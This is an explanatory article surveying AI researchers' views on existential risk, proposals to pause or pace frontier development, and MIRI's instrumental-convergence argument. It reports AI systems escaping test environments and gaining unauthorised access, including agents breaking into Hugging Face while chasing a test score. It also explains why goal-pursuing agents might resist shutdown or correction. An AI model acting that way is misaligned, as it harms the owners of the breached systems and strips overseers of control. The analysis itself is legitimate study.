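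Respondents' main worries varied with their views on AGI. The survey did not define AGI, but 51% of respondents agreed that it is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the main worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who agreed and 10% of those who disagreed. The type of employer seems to matter less, since Karanam reports that about the same share of respondents named existential risk in universities and in industry.

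### How 3% fits with a 5% chance of extinction

The Expert Survey's median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is compatible with the UCL result of 3%. The first figure is the probability a typical researcher assigned to the event, and the second is the share of researchers who named it as their greatest worry.

A researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, probably decades from now, and be certain that criminals already use AI to defraud people. If the UCL team asks for one worry, this researcher may well name malicious use, which is happening now and is easier to address. If every researcher thought and answered this way, nobody in the UCL survey would name existential risk, and the median in the Expert Survey would still be 5%.

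The Expert Survey's results show that researchers can have both kinds of concern. Grace and colleagues report that more than half of its 2023 respondents thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about AI spreading misinformation, strengthening authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Many of these people must also have given extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 5%, since at least half of all respondents did.

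O'Donovan and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". They did not record second or third worries, or ask how much effort each problem deserves. The result does show that extinction is seldom the first thing researchers think of when asked what worries them, which may surprise readers of headlines about the Expert Survey.

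### The dispute between the two survey teams

Each team has criticised the other's methods. The UCL team published a full report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. That October, AI Impacts, which runs the Expert Survey, argued that the UCL survey was larger than its own but worse in most other ways. It gave the UCL response rate as 4%, compared with 15% for the Expert Survey in 2023. The UCL team put its own rate at 7.6%.

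Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, but they count different people. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team analysed the answers of 4,260 (4.3%). The Expert Survey's 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, so 7.6% is the closer comparison. If we count only people who reached the end, the rates are 14% for the Expert Survey and 5.3% for UCL. On either measure, the Expert Survey's response rate was about twice UCL's or more, probably in part because it paid respondents.

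AI Impacts also objected that the UCL team had apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. According to the 2026 paper, this was because the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. A fifth is a lot to remove, but a missing tick probably has little to do with someone's views on extinction.

AI Impacts also complained that the UCL team had itself selected the survey population, in a way that was not transparent. The paper now describes the selection in some detail, but it calls the method "purposive, convenience sampling". Choosing names at random from a list does not make the list representative of the field.

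The complaint about non-response bias is harder to answer. AI Impacts looked up information about non-respondents and compared them with respondents. The UCL paper reports no such comparison, and acknowledges that people interested in its questions are unlikely to represent all AI researchers perfectly. Much of the survey was about responsibility and the public's role, so it may have appealed most to researchers who care about AI's present effects on society. That would have lowered the share who named existential risk, but there is no data to test this.

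O'Donovan and colleagues mainly criticize the Expert Survey for treating researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future. They think asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of opinion in the field, and leaves no room for respondents to describe risks in their own terms. They cite sociological research suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed.

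The criticism that the variety of researchers' views is hidden fits news reports about the Expert Survey better than the survey itself, whose published answers range from no risk at all to very high probabilities. But a respondent can't use a percentage to say that the question is badly posed or that something else matters more. An open question allows such answers, although asking for "one thing" also limits what respondents can say.

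The teams also want different things from expert opinion. Grace values researchers' guesses as a guide for policy because researchers are better informed than most people. O'Donovan and colleagues want surveys to help the field reflect on itself and start a conversation with the public. They recommend that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already cause clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

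Their results are not enough to justify that recommendation, because the number of people who worry about a danger is weak evidence of how likely or severe it is. A median probability of 5% also does not determine how much money or attention the risk of extinction should get.

### What researchers think the field should prioritise

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its members about priorities more directly. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of the 475 respondents would prioritize designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over directly pursuing AGI, while 23% preferred the reverse. The choice is somewhat artificial, since a company could try to build AGI while keeping its risks acceptable. Still, the answers suggest that most of these researchers do not see AGI as the field's main purpose.

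In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, so the result is not a prediction that AGI is far away, though people sometimes read it that way. A researcher who expects new methods to produce AGI within ten years could have given the same answer. This may explain why half of the UCL respondents called AGI inevitable while most of the AAAI respondents doubted that scaling would achieve it, although the two surveys asked different people.

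Researchers agree more about safety research. Respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey broadly agreed that research to reduce the risks of AI should get higher priority than it did at the time. People with many different opinions about extinction can hold this view, because the same kind of work can make a system less likely to mislead a user today.

Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academic researchers, 47% supported the strictest option, which requires explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of those in industry. Respondents were keen on government funding for AI in healthcare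 and education, but much less keen on funding for military AI.

### Researchers compared with the public

Researchers are more optimistic than the public about AI, but the two groups mostly worry about the same harms. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, did not believe AI could improve people's lives at all. Yet when both groups chose harms from a list, their top three were the same: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

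The Pew Research Center found something similar in the United States in 2025, when it compared public opinion with the answers of 1,013 AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, the experts were more optimistic about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

A 2025 study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard shows why a single scale from optimism to pessimism is misleading. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, about 8% of those they had contacted, and also members of the public. They then used a statistical method that groups people by the overall pattern of their answers about risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues give the size of each group:

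| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists is "ambivalent", meaning that they see both high risks and high benefits. This group is about twice as large as the positive group. Many respondents to the Expert Survey were also both worried and optimistic.

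### A ranking of 24 risks

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts using a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read each other's reasons, and can change their minds. The experts rated the severity of 24 types of risk over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Each expert rated only risks within their expertise.

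They did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and another in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm included very large financial losses as well as mass deaths. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
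|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this table means very little. The five severity scores lie within 0.05 points of each other on a five-point scale, and the probabilities have wide 95% confidence intervals, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics.

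Average severity can also hide the worst cases. Misalignment is not among the top five, but the experts gave it roughly a 17% chance of catastrophe without further safeguards, higher than the figure for false information. Presumably they thought false information would almost certainly do considerable damage, while misalignment might do either little harm or a great deal.

Several of the 24 risks could lead to extinction, so the list does not treat extinction as an alternative to present harms. Saeri and colleagues define dangerous capabilities as abilities, such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, that could cause mass harm through a malicious person, a misaligned system or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing to release AI before it is safe, which could make almost any other risk on the list worse.

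The experts agreed much less about what worried them most. When they could each pick three of the 24 risks, the top choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. The rankings for worry and severity also differed, as they may have in the UCL survey. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth for worry but only twentieth for severity.

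They agreed more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, they assigned high responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers have too little incentive to be careful because other people bear most of the harm.

Saeri and colleagues describe the probabilities as a summary of what the experts believe, which nobody has checked against real frequencies. They warn against combining the probabilities into an overall chance of disaster, because one event could involve several risks at once. People willing to spend three rounds rating AI's dangers may also take those dangers more seriously than most AI researchers do.

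### How fast AI should develop

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should be developed, and there is less survey evidence on this than on risk. In the 2023 Expert Survey, they were split over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A year later, about four in ten UCL respondents disagreed that AI "should be developed as quickly as possible", while 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who disagreed did not necessarily want a slowdown, because someone satisfied with the current speed would also disagree.

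People who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Only 5% of them named either worry, so those who did and those who wanted speed may have been mostly different people.

Both surveys are now more than two years old. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Without details of the sample and the question wording, one cannot tell whether opinion has shifted since 2024.

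In a poll reported in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

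## The view that development should be slowed or stopped

Some researchers go further than the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* and want companies to slow down or stop now, at least in developing superintelligence. Many of them rely on some version of an argument that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has been making for about two decades. The best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares.

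### The argument from instrumental convergence

The argument starts from the claim that very capable AI systems will pursue goals. In this sense, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions for their results and tries another route when it meets an obstacle, whether or not it is conscious. Companies deliberately build such systems because a customer who hands over a week's work needs a program that can get past obstacles unaided. Experience already supports this much. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the coding agents of 2025 could carry out software tasks that took hours. The claim that a superintelligence would hold to a stable set of goals for years is an extrapolation. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) calls goal-oriented behaviour "very likely".

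Developers can't reliably choose what those goals are. They train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing its goals in code, and many different goals would lead to the same good score. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who invented contraception. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual spot instead of the coin itself is a small laboratory example of the same problem.

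Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, describes a more current version of the problem in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). Companies now train agents "to get as much reward as they can", where reward is a score for success, and an agent may come to pursue something that was only correlated with reward. Evidence supports this step, but it comes from systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

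Bostrom's book described *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same means. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve less if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and more if it has money, computing power and influence. So a system could resist correction without hating people or valuing its own existence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008, and in 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of it mathematically.

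In a simplified case, an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it reach any of three others. If we know nothing about its goal, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, so staying on is the best choice in three cases out of four. If staying on lets the agent reach *n* outcomes, the share of cases in which staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 100% as *n* grows.

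However, this calculation treats goals as if they were drawn at random, and it assumes an agent that always chooses perfectly. Developers train systems to accept correction, and a system that gave enough weight to obeying a shutdown command would obey it whatever its other goals. How much the mathematics matters for real systems therefore depends on how badly training fails to give them the goals developers intend. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Christiano thinks recent incidents suggest that the danger is not just theoretical.

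MIRI's researchers expect that people could not always overcome an AI's resistance, because nothing stops AI at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Christiano adds that AI systems may soon automate AI research itself. He thinks methods could advance more in the six months after full automation than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

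This is the most theoretical part of the argument. A program can learn Go, which has fixed rules, by playing itself millions of times, but a system could not practise seizing power in the real world that way. It might also need factories, electricity and human cooperation for a long time. Christiano says the existing evidence is very uncertain on whether automated research would cause an intelligence explosion.

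MIRI concludes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Its researchers object to building it before anyone knows how to give it the right goals. They don't claim that existing chatbots will kill everyone, or that nobody could ever build a superintelligence safely.

### From near certainty to one in ten

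People who accept the outline of this argument still differ widely on how likely disaster is. Some of the difference may come from how they combine the steps. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, gets a 41% chance that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% each, the chance is about 6%. Yudkowsky has long objected to such calculations, because the steps are not independent and because people who split a claim into many stages tend to give each one too low a probability. These are fair objections to the method, but they don't show that the probability of disaster is close to 100%.

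Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is nearly certain. They call for an international ban on work towards superintelligence, with monitoring of the advanced chips it requires, and suggest a monitoring threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and other colleagues of theirs at MIRI (2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous kinds of research, but let people keep the AI applications they already have.

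Geoffrey Hinton's figure is much lower. On the BBC in September 2026, he called a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction a reasonable estimate, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports. In April 2024, he had put the existential threat above 50% as a personal impression, but said that allowing for colleagues who saw less danger brought it down to between 10 and 20%. Quoting Hinton can therefore mislead unless it is clear whether the figure includes that adjustment.

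In a 2023 interview, Yoshua Bengio estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%. In October 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, so his support for strong measures doesn't depend on the exact number. He also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. If LawZero succeeds, the argument from instrumental convergence would not apply to its system, since something without goals has no reason to resist shutdown, but the argument would still apply to the agents that companies sell.

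Christiano's estimates cover a much shorter period. In his September 2026 statement he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs. Two months later, in an interview published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Headlines reported this as "about 10%", but the remark is less precise than that. His earlier estimate would almost fit it, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. But he also said that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year.

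### A proposal to wait until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence without banning it indefinitely. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes "Plan A", a scenario in which governments avoid both outcomes.

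In Plan A, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders can check their work. In the scenario, each country also accepts that the other could destroy its computing power, much as nuclear powers accept that they could destroy each other.

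The openness is meant to address a danger that MIRI's argument leaves out. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that even if a company made a superintelligence obey, a handful of people would control it for some months and could use it to take over the world. A ban that left one secret project running would make this danger worse. But publishing research makes it easier for someone outside the agreement to build a dangerous system, so the plan relies heavily on controlling the hardware.

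Slower development in this scenario is still very fast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe its economic growth as "roughly doubling every year".

### Two letters and a resignation

The March 2023 letter called for a pause only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Laboratories were to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. If they refused to pause, governments were to impose a moratorium. Bengio signed the letter. Hinton, who was about to leave Google, did not, and told Reuters that May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic". Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought its demands were too weak. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

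In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This time both Hinton and Bengio signed. The letter had asked for a pause of a fixed number of months, but the statement sets a condition that developers would have to meet, which puts the burden of proof on them. The statement doesn't say who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus.

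The most widely read warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on the social network X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a former safety researcher, but by his own account he spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had been helping to make the systems more capable, so the tendency of people who already worry about AI to choose safety careers doesn't explain his view.

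Coxon also wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" the technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Several publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Alex Turner, who worked on the mathematics of instrumental convergence and had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded. He had no estimate of the probability of literal extinction, but thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

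These replies show that some people inside the companies, including some in senior jobs, have this fear, but not how common it is, because Zeteo collected replies from people who spoke up in agreement. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could also honestly say that AI "could" kill everyone. Coxon told ABC News that people talked about the big risks around twice a week wherever one worked in the company, and more often in recent months.

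Semafor counted Christiano among the "AI pioneers" who backed Coxon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement came out a day after Coxon's posts and expresses a similar fear, but it doesn't mention Coxon. Christiano wrote it to explain why he was joining the board of one of the two companies Coxon had accused. He thinks the industry is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and that he can do more about it from inside.

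Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Coxon welcomed this as "a substantial step".

### Whether experience could refute the argument

Critics can object that no evidence would count against this case. Its supporters see a warning when an AI system misbehaves, and when one behaves well they can say that it is too weak to rebel or clever enough to hide its intentions. They also want to forbid the decisive test, which would be to build a superintelligence and see what happens.

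Part of the reply is that supporters do make predictions that can fail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the speed they predicted. They later revised this estimate to about 75%. But these predictions are about how quickly AI improves, so they don't test whether a more capable system would turn on people.

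The evidence on behaviour is harder to use, and the rules of probability limit how either side can use it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods produce dangerous goals. They expect a 50% chance of seeing serious misbehaviour by now if the methods do, and a 20% chance if they don't. Seeing misbehaviour should raise their estimate that the methods produce dangerous goals from 50% to 71%, and seeing none should lower it to 38%. Anyone who treats the incidents of 2026 as evidence for the argument must therefore accept that their absence would have been evidence against it. Yudkowsky popularised this rule under the name "conservation of expected evidence".

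Good behaviour by today's models must therefore carry some weight as evidence. Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil debated the question in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and how much weight to give it was one of their main disagreements. Supporters of a halt have good reason to give it little, because a system that couldn't win a conflict with humans has reason to cooperate whatever its goals. A reliable way to read a system's goals from its inner workings would be a better test, and it would not require building a superintelligence. If this test kept finding the intended goals in increasingly capable systems, MIRI's argument would be seriously weakened.

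### Verifying a halt

Each party to an agreement would have a reason to cheat, and software is easy to hide. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and went on to run a huge secret weapons programme.

The largest AI training runs are easier to detect than a biology laboratory because they need many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. It is harder to tell permitted uses of those chips from forbidden ones. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for this are not ready. On this account, countries could verify a treaty to pause training today, but probably only by shutting down data centres, at great expense, and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for ordinary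 use.

A strict limit on computing power would also be incomplete, because better data and algorithms would keep improving AI, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. That is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too, but ideas are much harder to monitor than data centers. A halt might therefore delay progress by years without stopping it entirely.

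Supporters of a pause must also say when it would end. Finke reviewed earlier treaties on nuclear, naval and biological weapons and on the environment, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for safe development. Countries could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

### The country that keeps going

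If the United States stopped and China did not, a Chinese laboratory could take the lead and create the same danger. This is a strong objection to a lasting halt by one country, and most supporters of a halt accept it. Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both propose a deal between the United States and China. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control agreement that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other will neglect safety.

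Whether such a deal is in a country's interest depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose they value winning the race at 10 points and a catastrophe at minus 100, and their rival has agreed to stop. They gain by cheating only if they think the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%, because above that the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a treaty needs both governments to take the danger seriously. Finke assumes they would, and that they would see AI much as governments saw nuclear war in the 1960s.

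A country outside the agreement could still catch up. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the quickest any frontier data centre has been built so far is around four months. He therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider started to build.

Christiano argues that the worry about China is a reason to pause part of the work immediately. He told Patel that the laboratories' security is too weak to keep their methods secret, so a rival may steal each improvement they make. If a company later slowed down because its models had become dangerous, that rival could race ahead. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which would take months and possibly a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover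 risk next year at about 10%*. The United States would lose less of its lead than under a general halt, although Chinese laboratories would still make their own discoveries. Christiano concedes that few people share his view.

Even those who propose an international deal think it is unlikely. Plan A puts the chance of one at 3 to 15%, according to a column by the company Timewell. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still right to recommend a deal, even to an audience that would probably not listen.

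## The view that building should continue under safeguards

Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, but not for a halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies should keep training new models, but slowly enough that they can make each one safe and outside evaluators can confirm it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has publicly supported the ability to slow down, according to a comment by the Google researcher Stephanie Chan on *Pacing the Frontier*.

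### Why the companies build

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei writes that he feels the urgency personally. How much this counts against caution depends on the length of the delay. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would lead to at most about 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, in expectation, about 80 million of the people alive today. Large benefits are therefore a strong reason to oppose a long halt that makes nobody safer, but they give little reason to oppose a short delay that reduces the risk.

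Amodei also thinks that if careful companies didn't build AI, others would, possibly "authoritarian powers". Anthropic has called its work "a calculated bet", in a passage quoted by the law and national security site Lawfare. The company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. With the right choices, he writes, people can make the risks "very small".

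He thinks one careful company can also improve the others, through what he calls a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Another argument for building is that safety research needs capable models to study. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He likens learning about dangerous AI from those models to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But next year's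 models will presumably teach researchers even more, so a company could use the same reasoning to justify every further step.

Supporters of this position expect to tighten their precautions as evidence arrives. Amodei says two developments changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score well on a test. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could do so safely.

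Agreeing in advance on what would count as enough evidence is hard. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a working group that tried in October 2026 to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Its members' proposals ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, thinks they disagreed because some pictured a better version of today's AI and others pictured a machine whose thinking no human could follow.

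### The September plan

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Altman replied that it was "a great idea" and that OpenAI would do the same. The blogger Manton Reece quotes the reply in a post also titled *Pacing the Frontier*.

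Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments because some such agreements are legally difficult. Chan mentions competition law as one obstacle. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. This did not mean they agreed on a speed. In November, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic delayed training its next model.

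### What the employees asked for

Amodei took his title from *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by employees of frontier companies. An early version had 1,171 signatories. The number reached 1,324 within days (Willison, 2026) and later 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google. A copy of the list from 28 July has 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously.

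The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked only that the US government support work on the necessary tools, and they named no level of danger at which anyone should slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording.

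People who disagree about the danger could support such a modest request. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, thought deliberate pacing might never be necessary and could do more harm than good if badly designed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but expected that automated research could make it so within a couple of years.

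### Safety researchers who stay

Evan Hubinger estimates the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist who works on safety at Google DeepMind, also put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more, though he gave no deadline, and called that "ridiculously high". He said this in one of a series of videos described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Both researchers signed the July statement.

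Hubinger works for Anthropic, which he thinks has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He partly explained why he stays when he wrote that the company "is trying its best". A researcher in that position can also reason that the company will build its models anyway, so resigning would only remove someone who is trying to make them safer. Christiano joined OpenAI's board for a similar reason.

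This reasoning holds only to the extent that safety researchers have influence. Employees in the same series of videos said their companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, found it increasingly hard to shape the technology's direction from inside.

Hadfield and Song expressed less alarm in their comments but gave no probabilities, so it is harder to say how low their estimates are. Conitzer points out that an Anthropic post about recursive self-improvement predicted only gradual changes for most people, even if laboratory research became very fast, because drug trials and elections would still take as long as ever. Someone could accept this forecast about the speed of change and still fear a loss of control.

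In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to all numerical estimates of existential risk from AI. Gold argues that when the head of alignment science says "10%", people take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. The objection applies equally to an insider who says 0.1%.

### Why a company may not slow down alone

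If one company slows down and its rivals don't, it loses customers and researchers, and the most advanced models may come from someone less careful. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

Investors add to the pressure to keep building. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown. The US government may not want a slowdown either. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't.

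Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much this is purely a coordination problem. He argues that if what you are doing is very dangerous, you should just slow down. A simple model shows that whether he is right depends partly on how large the danger is.

### Two parties deciding whether to start

Conitzer imagines two parties, which could be companies or countries, that must each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each process that anyone starts also causes expected damage *r* to both parties. If one party starts alone, it therefore gets 1 − *r* and the other gets −*r*. If both start and the damage adds up, each gets 1 − 2*r*. If neither starts, both get 0. Conitzer works through three values of *r*:

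| Damage *r* | Both start | One starts | Best choice for each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 each | 0.75 for the starter, −0.25 for the other | Start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | −0.5 each | 0.25 for the starter, −0.75 for the other | Start, though both would do better if neither did |
| 1.5 | −2 each | −0.5 for the starter, −1.5 for the other | Do not start |

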